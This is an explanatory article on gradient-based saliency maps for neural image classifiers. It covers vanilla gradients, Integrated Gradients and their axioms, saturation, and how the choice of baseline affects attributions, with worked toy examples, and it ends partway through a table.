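# Gradient-based saliency maps: how they fail, what averaging repairs, and how the maps are tested

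## How a gradient becomes a saliency map

A saliency map is an array of numbers, the same shape as the input to a neural network, that scores each input feature by its importance to one of the network's outputs. For an image, the features are pixels, and the map usually appears as a heatmap. People use these maps to find out what a trained network depends on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a flaw that good accuracy on similar photographs would not reveal. The simplest maps consist of the derivative of the network's output with respect to each pixel. Most of the more elaborate methods start from the same derivative, so its meaning and defects carry over to them.

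### The classifier and its scores

An image classifier takes an image, written as a long vector x of numbers, and returns one number for each class it knows. The number for class c is the class score, or logit, S_c(x), and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Most saliency methods explain a class's score (its logit, S_c) rather than its softmax probability, P_c. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated synthetic images that maximise one class. They noted that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. Gradients have the same problem. The gradient of P_c equals P_c times the difference between the gradient of S_c and a probability-weighted average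 of the gradients of all the scores, so a pixel can affect the probability of "gazelle" solely by changing the score for "impala". The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also takes the logit as the output to explain.

The network computes the scores from the image through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(z, 0), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero.

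A network of this kind is piecewise linear. For any image, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, every step in the network is linear, so the whole network is a single linear function of the pixels. The input space therefore divides into regions with one linear function in each. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) builds on this observation, and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) describes how deep networks can divide the space into exponentially more regions than shallow networks with the same number of units.

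A toy network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to see this:

S = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂)

At the point (2, 1), the first ReLU receives 2 and is on, while the second receives −1 and is off. The network there is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, and S is 4. At (4, 1), both are on, the network is x₁ + 5x₂ − 2, and S is 7. The two formulas agree along the border x₁ = 3x₂, so the output is continuous there, but the gradient jumps from (2, 2) to (1, 5).

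### The vanilla gradient

The vanilla gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂S_c/∂x_i, one for each input feature, evaluated at the input. Each entry is the rate at which the class score changes as that feature alone changes. For the toy network, the gradient is (2, 2) at the first point and (1, 5) at the second.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, also computes this gradient. In training it gives the derivative of an error with respect to the weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels. A forward pass through the network records which ReLUs are on. The backward pass starts at the chosen class score with the value 1 and moves down layer by layer, multiplying by the weights at each linear step. At each ReLU, it keeps the value if the unit was on and replaces it with zero if the unit was off. The number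 that reaches a pixel is a sum over every path from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). At (4, 1), x₂ reaches the toy output by two paths, which contribute 2 × 1 and (−1) × (−3), so the gradient with respect to x₂ is 5.

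Gradients are attractive because they take little computation. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all pixels at once. Nudging the inputs one at a time would take a separate forward pass for each one, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs.

Using this derivative to explain single predictions goes back to Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They worked with classifiers in general and took the gradient of the class probability, not the logit. They read it much as people do now, with the sign of an entry showing whether raising the feature raises or lowers the prediction, and the size showing how strongly. They tried it on classifiers of iris flowers, handwritten digits and the toxicity of drug-like molecules.

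Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks, using a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They reasoned that if a score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight is a natural measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near any one image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it as one, with the gradient as the weights. They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a localisation contest. Their network, trained without boxes, reached a top-5 error of 46.4 percent, while the winning entry, trained with object locations, reached 29.9 percent. The gradient therefore contains information about where an object is, but a localisation contest cannot show whether it also reflects what the class score depends on.

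Averaging appears in both of these early papers, years before anyone proposed it as a separate method. Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps of ten crops and reflections of each image. In an appendix, Baehrens and colleagues suggested replacing the gradient at a point with the mean of the gradients in a small box around it, to reduce the effect of outliers in the training data.

### Sensitivity and attribution

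A gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. People who ask which pixels made the network answer "gazelle" usually want an attribution, which is the share of the output due to each feature. Sensitivity and attribution can differ even in the simplest model.

The function f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ equals −5 at the point (1, 4), and its gradient is (3, −2) everywhere. Judged by the size of the gradient, x₁ is the more important feature, since adding 0.1 to it changes the output by 0.3, while adding 0.1 to x₂ changes it by 0.2. Multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature gives (3, −8), known as gradient × input, and now the entry for x₂ is much larger. The two entries add up to −5, which is the difference between the output at (1, 4) and the output at (0, 0). This property, that attributions sum to the output minus the output at some reference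 input, is called completeness.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same point with two investments. Suppose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B, and someone has put $100,000 into A and $1,000 into B. The next dollar should go into B, but A still accounts for $105,000 of the eventual capital and B for $10,000. Both rankings are correct, because the first measures the effect of adding a dollar and the second measures how much each investment contributes in total. Ancona and colleagues hold that an explanation should usually measure the effect of a feature's presence, as the second ranking does, and that raw gradients suit tasks such as finding the smallest change to an image that would alter the prediction.

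Gradient × input is a full attribution only when the model is linear. For other models, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. This estimate can be wrong. At (4, 1), the toy network's gradient × input scores are 4 and 5, which sum to 9, but the output falls by only 7 when the input goes to (0, 0). The estimate is too high because the first ReLU switches off at (0.8, 0.2), four fifths of the way along the straight line to (0, 0), and the gradient at (4, 1) doesn't reflect this change. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the whole line, removes the discrepancy.

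### From numbers to a picture

To view a gradient as a map, someone has to turn its 150,528 signed numbers into colours. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that how this is done can greatly change the impression a map gives. The choices are easy to overlook because published figures often show only the result.

A saliency map can keep the gradient's sign or discard it. Simonyan and colleagues plotted absolute values, so a pixel that strongly lowers the score looks the same as one that strongly raises it. Ancona and colleagues left such maps out of their comparison for this reason. Whether the sign is informative depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues take a positive gradient as evidence for the class on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are always white on black. In ordinary photographs, a ball may be darker or lighter than its surroundings, and the gradient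 on it is negative or positive accordingly, although the network recognises a ball in both cases. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for such photographs.

In a colour image, each pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, which must be combined into a single score. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three. If the derivatives are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, this rule gives the pixel a score of 0.5, whereas adding them gives only 0.1 because the first two cancel.

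The colour scale also matters, because gradient maps tend to contain a few pixels with values far above the rest. If the brightest colour stands for the largest value, everything else may come out almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. In a map of 224 × 224 pixels, this draws the top 500 or so at full brightness, which brings out the structure in the rest but hides any differences among those top pixels.

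Of the steps here, multiplying by the input changes the map's appearance the most, and it is the only one that also changes what the map means. The product usually looks sharper than the gradient, but some of that sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge between black and white will appear in the product even where the gradient has no edge. The multiplication can also hide the object. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, with black encoded as 0. A network may classify the image correctly because of the ball, and its gradient may be large there, but every pixel of the ball scores zero, so only the background can appear in the map. If white were encoded as 0, the background would score zero instead. Many networks take images from which the training set's average has been subtracted, and in those cases the pixels that match the average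 score zero.

### Two related methods and two measures of similarity

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which runs the same backward pass but also sets every negative value that arrives at a ReLU to zero. The pictures are crisp, but their values are not the derivative of anything the network computes. At (4, 1) in the toy network, the rule blocks the path through the second ReLU and returns (2, 2), while the true gradient is (1, 5).

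Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps still have a spatial layout. It weights each feature map by the gradient of the class score, averaged over that map, then adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part. This gives a coarse heatmap (14 × 14 cells for some common networks) that software then stretches over the image.

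Spearman rank correlation measures how alike two saliency maps are by ordering the pixels of each map from lowest to highest score and comparing the two orderings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The result depends on whether the scores keep their signs, since a map and its exact negative have a correlation of −1 with signs and 1 after taking absolute values. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore reports both versions. Agreement between different methods is often modest. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

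The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch on average brightness, contrast and whether their pixel values rise and fall together. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. SSIM is closer than a rank correlation to what a viewer would call similar, but a low value is ambiguous. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that a random map with no correlation to the original minimises the expected absolute SSIM, so a method can score low just because its maps are noisy.

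### Four ways to fail

Saturation occurs when a feature has already raised the score and the function has flattened, so the gradient on an important pixel is close to zero. Some methods avoid this by measuring against a reference image, the baseline, but their maps can change with the choice of baseline. Noise is the speckle of high and low scores on neighbouring pixels within a single map. The jump from (2, 2) to (1, 5) in the toy network is a small example of one suspected cause. Instability means that the map can change markedly while the prediction stays the same, whether after an imperceptible change to the image, a second training run or a different setting of the method.

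## Saturation, and how Integrated Gradients answers it

To define saturation exactly, let F be the output to explain, usually the class score, and let the baseline x′ differ from the input x only in feature i. The feature is saturated when F(x) is well away from F(x′) but ∂F/∂x_i at x is approximately zero. The smallest example has one feature and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 0, the output is 0. At x = 2, the ReLU receives −1 and is off, so the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. Since x is the only feature, it must account for the whole rise from 0 to 1, but the vanilla gradient and gradient × input (2 × 0) both give it a score of 0. That score is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since a small change in x at 2 doesn't change the output, but it is wrong as an attribution.

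In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for the same flattening in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They scaled the brightness of 30 random photographs by a factor α, from 0 (black) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class levelled off in all 30, and in most of them by about α = 0.2. The softmax causes some of this, because the gradient of a probability P_c contains the factor P_c(1 − P_c), which is only 0.006 when P_c is 0.994. But the class scores and the activations in the intermediate layers levelled off too. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesized that the gradients of important features flatten only after the network has learned those features well.

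One of their photographs shows a reflex camera, which the network recognised with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network could recognise the camera without them. This is a single image, and blacking out a region is a much larger change than the tiny ones a gradient describes. Still, it shows that the pixels a real network's output is most sensitive to can differ from those responsible for its prediction.

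### Averaging the gradient along a line

Integrated Gradients (IG) replaces the gradient at the input with the average gradient on the way there from the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of feature i as

IG_i(x, x′) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image, the points in between are dimmed copies of the input.

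For f, take the baseline 0 and the input 2, so the moving point is 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise in the output. A computer approximates the integral with a sum. With four equal steps and the gradient taken at the middle of each, the points are x = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is ½, so the score is again 1.

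IG also corrects the discrepancy in the toy network S = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂), where the gradient × input scores at (4, 1) summed to 9 instead of 7. On the line from (0, 0) to (4, 1), the gradient is (−1, 3) for the first fifth, while the first ReLU is off, and (1, 5) for the rest. The average gradient is (0.6, 4.6), and multiplying it by (4, 1) elementwise gives scores of 2.4 and 4.6, which sum to 7.

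By the chain rule, the rate at which F changes along the line is the sum, over all features, of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating each term gives that feature's IG score, so the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues stated this result for any F that is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) points out that these conditions are not quite enough. Its proof requires F to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its steepness never exceeds some fixed bound, and differentiable at almost every point of the line itself. ReLU networks meet the first condition but can fail the second if the line runs along a border between two linear regions. For example, neither partial derivative of max(x₁, x₂) exists on the line from (0, 0) to (1,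 1).

### Computation, cost and the check on the sum

To compute an IG map:

1. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of steps m.
2. Form m inputs x′ + α_k(x − x′) at evenly spaced values of α.
3. Run a forward and a backward pass on each one to get the gradient of the class score.
4. Average the m gradients pixel by pixel and multiply by x − x′.
5. Add up all the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is too large, raise m and repeat.

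Integrated Gradients takes m backward passes instead of the vanilla gradient's one. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of its exact value, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies IG to language models, used far more. Its final calculation took 73,216 gradient evaluations, with 512 points for each of 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for each of five more.

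The original recipe takes the gradient at the far end of each step (α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1). The score for f is 0.8 with five steps and 0.96 with 25, so the error here is 1/m. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports that the error of an IG variant also roughly halves each time the number of steps doubles. For a fixed number of steps, uneven spacing can be more accurate. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an error bound that grows with the rate at which the gradient changes and with the square of the step length, and it places the points to lower that bound.

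Step 5 checks only the total, so it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel in the sum. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness gap equals the numerical error of the summed integral. For example, ReLU(1 − x₂) − ReLU(1 − x₁) has exact scores of 1 and −1 at (2, 2) with baseline (0, 0), but five steps of the original recipe give 0.8 and −0.8. The gap is still zero, because these scores sum to 0 and the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input. A single step gives scores of 0 and 0, which also pass the check.

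Comparing whole maps at different values of m catches such cases. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which credits the output to paths through the network, compares each contribution with its value at 512 steps. The total was within 1 percent at 8 steps, the smallest setting, and at 64 steps the errors in individual contributions were at least 100 times smaller than a typical contribution. The gap can also mislead in the other direction. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of Earth-system models, found that maps made with 4 and 8 steps already correlated well while the completeness gap at 4 steps still varied considerably. A small gap is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a settled map, so it seems sensible to also double m and compare the two maps.

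### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues based their case for IG on a list of properties that any attribution method should have. They did not rely on experiments because, they argued, when a saliency map does badly on a test, one cannot tell whether the fault lies with the map, the model or the unnatural images that the test creates. In the table, A_i(F) is the score of feature i for the output F, with the input x and the baseline x′ held fixed.

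| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Vanilla gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score | x_j = x′_j for all j ≠ i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′) ⇒ A_i(F) ≠ 0 | Breaks it |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | ∂F/∂x_i = 0 everywhere ⇒ A_i(F) = 0 | Satisfies it |
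| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores | F(z) = G(z) for all z ⇒ A(F) = A(G) | Satisfies it |
| Linearity | The scores of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores | A(aF + bG) = aA(F) + bA(G) | Satisfies it |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output | Σ_i A_i(F) = F(x) − F(x′) | Breaks it |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores | Swapping z_i and z_j never changes F(z), x_i = x_j and x′_i = x′_j ⇒ A_i(F) = A_j(F) | Satisfies it |

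The vanilla gradient violates both sensitivity (a) and completeness on f. The input 2 and the baseline 0 differ in the function's only feature and give outputs of 1 and 0. Sensitivity (a) therefore requires a nonzero score, and completeness requires a score of exactly 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0. Guided Backpropagation also violates sensitivity (a), because the ReLU is off at x = 2 and no signal passes back through it.

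DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also pass scores backward through the network, avoid the flat region by using finite differences from a baseline instead of derivatives. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that both methods therefore lack implementation invariance, and give as a counterexample two networks that compute the same function but to which each method assigns different scores. This happens because the chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for finite differences, so the scores depend on how a network breaks the calculation into layers.

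IG depends only on the function's derivatives, so it is implementation invariant wherever they exist. On a border between linear regions, the scores can also depend on the software's conventions. For example, max(x₁, x₂) can be written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ or as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. If the software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, as is common, then IG along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives scores of (0, 1) for the first version and (1, 0) for the second. This discrepancy requires x₁ and x₂ to be exactly equal along the whole line, which can happen in a uniform patch of background.

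*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that completeness needs a baseline, because removing the baseline from the axiom leads to a contradiction. None of the axioms determines which baseline to use.

### Path methods and the claim of uniqueness

A straight line is only one route from the baseline to the input. For any path γ(α) with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, a path method gives feature i the score

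A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂x_i × (dγ_i/dα) dα

Lerma and Lucas show how the path affects the scores, using F = x₁x₂ and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of x₁ is the area under the path in the unit square, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. A straight line gives ½ to each. The curve x₂ = x₁² gives ⅓ and ⅔, and moving x₁ first and then x₂ gives 0 and 1. Each pair adds up to 1, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one path over another.

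Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line by claiming, first, that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, and second, that IG is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. The first claim rests on a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project among the people whose demands it serves. IG corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974.

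From the start, Sundararajan and colleagues allowed an exception for methods that average over many paths. One of these, the Shapley–Shubik method, switches features from baseline to input one at a time, averages over every possible order, and satisfies all the same axioms. It can disagree sharply with IG. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), IG gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. Shapley–Shubik gives ½ to each, because the output rises only when the second feature is switched, and each feature is second in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer to the other "seems somewhat subjective". They also had practical reasons for preferring IG, since n features have n! orders and the partly switched inputs may be unlike anything in the training data.

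### What the uniqueness proofs need

Both steps of the argument have gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem applies only to smooth cost functions that never fall as demand grows, and to rules that never charge anyone a negative amount. A class score can fall as a pixel gets brighter, so negative attributions must be allowed, and the axioms then permit methods that the theorem excluded.

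Paths that double back are among these. For F = x₁x₂, one such path goes all the way round the unit square before it stops at (1, 1): right, up, left, down, right, up. The scores are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They satisfy completeness, and the method is linear and implementation invariant, and it gives a score of zero to features that have no effect. Yet x₁ gets a negative score although raising it can never lower the output, and each further lap lowers the score of x₁ by 1 and raises that of x₂ by 1. Averaging the scores from paths that move steadily from baseline to input could not give this result.

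Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline towards their input values. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom, completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly those that average over steady paths. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the scores exist and almost none of the paths runs along a border between regions. This family of methods is large and includes both IG and Shapley–Shubik.

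The symmetry step fails for a simpler reason. Symmetry constrains the path only when two features have equal values at both ends, so a path can be straight in those cases and curved in all others. Lerma and Lucas wrote down such a path, admitted it was artificial and saw no reason to use it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), however, curve the path on purpose to fit it to the model, and both include proofs that their methods preserve symmetry.

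Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, closed this gap with affine scale invariance. This axiom requires the scores to stay the same when a feature is converted, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. Such conversions can turn any baseline and input that differ in every feature into (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1). All features then have equal values at each end, so symmetry requires the path to follow the diagonal. Undoing the conversions turns the diagonal into the straight line between the original baseline and input. IG is therefore the only method based on a single steady path that satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance.

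Their other characterizations do not assume a path. One adds proportionality to affine scale invariance, completeness, linearity and non-decreasing positivity. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's score must be proportional to its value. Another replaces symmetry with a stronger condition: if the model is steeper in one feature than in another, the steeper feature must get at least as high a score per unit of change. A third uses products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, IG divides the output in proportion to the exponents, giving 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, while the Shapley value splits it equally. For smooth models, IG is the only method that divides every such product in proportion to the exponents and also satisfies a continuity condition.

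These theorems are sound, but each proves uniqueness only under a condition that someone could reasonably reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn remark that proportionality looks more natural for dividing the returns on an investment than for explaining a model. They also think there is probably no single best attribution method, and they read the extra axioms as describing the settings in which IG is preferable. Someone who wants to use IG to explain an image classifier still has to argue that the axioms suit attribution to pixels.

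### From axioms to useful maps

For a 224 × 224 colour image, completeness is one equation in 150,528 unknowns. The other axioms narrow the choice by comparing scores across models or features, but they don't cover what a person wants to learn from the map. The original motivation for IG was to concentrate on the part of the line where the network forms its prediction, and experiments are needed to test whether its maps do this.

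Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that they often do not. Using 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they split the line at the point where the class score had completed 90 percent of its rise and computed IG separately for each part. In Inception-v3, the split came at α = 0.28 on average. The scores from the later, saturated part summed to 10 percent of the change in output, but their absolute values added up to about 2.5 times those from the earlier part. The ratio was about 1.8 in the other two networks. The full Inception-v3 map was also more similar to the map from the saturated part (cosine similarity 0.88, where 1 means identical up to scale) than to the map from the earlier part (0.63).

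The example f doesn't show this problem because it has only one feature. Where the output is flat along the line, the terms (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i must add up to about zero, but with thousands of pixels, individual terms can still be large because positive and negative ones cancel. IG then adds up each pixel's terms over the whole flat stretch. Using probabilities instead of class scores can reduce the effect, because the factor P_c(1 − P_c) shrinks every gradient when the network is nearly certain. This may be why Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked with probabilities in 2016, saw gradients almost vanish at high α in the camera photograph, while Miglani and colleagues found that class-score gradients stayed well above zero.

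Dividing the scores from the earlier part by 0.9 makes them sum to the same total as IG, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either map. Miglani and colleagues compared the maps by blacking out pixels and measuring how much faster the class score fell when they started with the highest-ranked pixels than when they started with the lowest-ranked. In Inception-v3, the earlier part scored 0.284, full IG 0.249 and the saturated part 0.157, and the order was the same in the other networks. This favours dropping the saturated part, although blacked-out images are open to the objection about unnatural inputs that led Sundararajan and colleagues to use axioms. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) draws a similar conclusion from inspecting maps, and its method concentrates the calculation where the class score changes quickly. Plotting the class score against α, as Miglani and colleagues recommend,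 shows whether the score has a long flat stretch for a given image.

The axioms also don't limit how much a map can change when the input changes slightly. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG scores for a ReLU network can fail to be Lipschitz continuous in the input, meaning there is no fixed bound on how fast the scores change.

IG has still helped people find real faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, and noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. The architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically. Symmetry guarantees equal scores for features that play equal roles, but equal scores can also arise by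 coincidence, so they had to inspect the network to confirm the flaw.

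## Dependence on the baseline, and averaging over baselines

Each Integrated Gradients (IG) score contains the factor x_i − x′_i, the difference between a feature's value and its baseline value. When a pixel matches the baseline, this factor is zero and so is the score, no matter how steeply the output changes with that pixel. IG with a black baseline therefore gives every black pixel a score of zero, just as gradient × input does when black is encoded as 0.

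A two-pixel example shows how much IG scores can depend on the baseline. Let f = x₂ − x₁, a simple edge detector, where 0 is black and 1 is white. At the input (0, 1), f is 1 and is equally sensitive to both pixels. IG gives the two pixels scores of 0 and 1 with a black baseline (0, 0), 1 and 0 with a white baseline (1, 1), and ½ and ½ with a mid-grey baseline (½, ½). The output is 0 at all three baselines and the scores sum to 1 each time, so we can't choose between the baselines by checking completeness or by checking that the model's output is neutral at the baseline.

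The same thing happens in real maps. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows a photograph of a killer whale in which IG leaves out the black parts of the animal. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) shows a Doberman whose black coat gets no credit while the white background does. Sturmfels and colleagues also give a more worrying medical example, in which a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal. If the baseline is a vector of zeros, IG gives blood sugar no importance in the prediction that the patient is at high risk.

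Sundararajan and colleagues knew that IG has this property, which follows from the purpose of a baseline. A baseline represents the absence of features, and an absent feature should get no credit. But black, or a blood sugar of 0, is also a value that a real input can have.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because it defines the comparison being made. Asking why a patient's risk is higher than the average patient's is different from asking why it is higher than a healthy patient's, and the answers should differ too. An average can still be a poor baseline, since the mean of many states may be a state that never occurs. The study applied IG to Lorenz-63, a three-variable model of convection, with the mean state as the baseline. All three variables got low scores near the centre of the region that the system moves through, presumably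 because states there are close to the mean.

### Black, blurred, random and real images

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines for Inception V4, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Each has a drawback.

| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, often black | Fill the image with a single value | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel value to the farther end of its range | It still contains much information about the image, so it represents absence poorly |
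| Blur | Blur the input | Pixels that resemble their neighbours score low |
| Uniform noise | Draw each value at random from the valid range | Some pixels match the baseline by chance |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the input | Some pixels match the baseline by chance |
| Training images | Draw real images from the training set | The average over many images settles slowly |

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the resulting maps on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either a mean value or a blurred version and recorded how fast the class score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines, and the blurred baseline did equally well when the replacement was also a blur. When they instead replaced a box around each map's centre of mass, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better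 than a random map, perhaps because most objects are near the middle of a photograph. They did not name a best baseline. They had given every method 500 samples, although averages over many baselines need more samples than a single black image, and they called their blur and noise settings somewhat arbitrary.

The blurred baseline did well when the test blurred deleted pixels because the baseline and the test used the same replacement values. In a linear model with weights w_i, replacing pixel i with the value b_i lowers the output by w_i(x_i − b_i), which is the pixel's IG score with baseline b. A test that fills deleted pixels with b will therefore favour IG with the same b. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves a case of this for a linear toy model, showing that any ranking that differs from that of gradient × input gets a worse score when zeros replace the deleted pixels. Tests of this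 kind can't settle which baseline is right, because running one requires choosing a baseline for the deleted pixels.

Changing the baseline can affect a score more than changing the method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored maps of 500 ImageNet photographs by the difference between two tests, one that inserts the top-ranked pixels and one that deletes them. IG scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Guided Integrated Gradients, which adapts the path to the model, scored 0.254, 0.332 and 0.288 with the same three baselines. It was far ahead of IG with the zero baseline but slightly behind with the blurred one, so a comparison at one baseline is weak evidence of which path is better.

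For data other than images, researchers have to decide again which baseline represents an absent input. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) explains a network that detects depression from recordings of brain activity, and it uses two baselines. One is a flat signal of zeros, which represents no brain activity. The other is random noise that has the mean and variance of the training recordings but not their patterns in time.

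### Adding a constant to every input

A baseline can also change without anyone meaning to change it. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrated this with two networks that make identical predictions. Network 1 takes an image x, and network 2 takes x + m, where m is the same array of numbers for every image. A neuron in the first layer of network 1 computes w·x + b before its ReLU. If the same neuron in network 2 has the bias b − w·m, it computes

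w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The shift cancels, so the two networks have the same activations, outputs and gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argued that the networks' saliency maps should also be the same, a requirement they named input invariance.

They tested it on MNIST digits with a three-layer network with 1,024 ReLUs per layer. Network 1 received pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. For network 2, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0. Both networks were 98.3 percent accurate.

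A two-pixel example shows what happened to the maps. Suppose network 1 computes 2x₁ + x₂ and its input is (1, 0), a white stroke on a black background. After the shift, the input is (0, −1) and network 2 computes 2x₁ + x₂ + 3. Both networks output 2 and have the gradient (2, 1). But gradient × input gives (2, 0) for network 1 and (0, −1) for network 2, so the credit moves from the stroke to the background and changes sign.

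IG with an all-zero baseline gives these same two maps because the networks are linear. The zero vector represents a black image in network 1 but a white image in network 2. If the baseline is instead a black image for both, which is (0, 0) in network 1 and (−1, −1) in network 2, then x − x′ is (1, 0) for both networks and both maps are (2, 0).

Kindermans and colleagues then changed m from a uniform −1 to a checkerboard. Their baseline, the black image, was a uniform image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset, so it lacked the checkerboard that every shifted input now contained. The pattern therefore appeared in x − x′ and then in the map.

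| Map | Uniform shift | Checkerboard shift |
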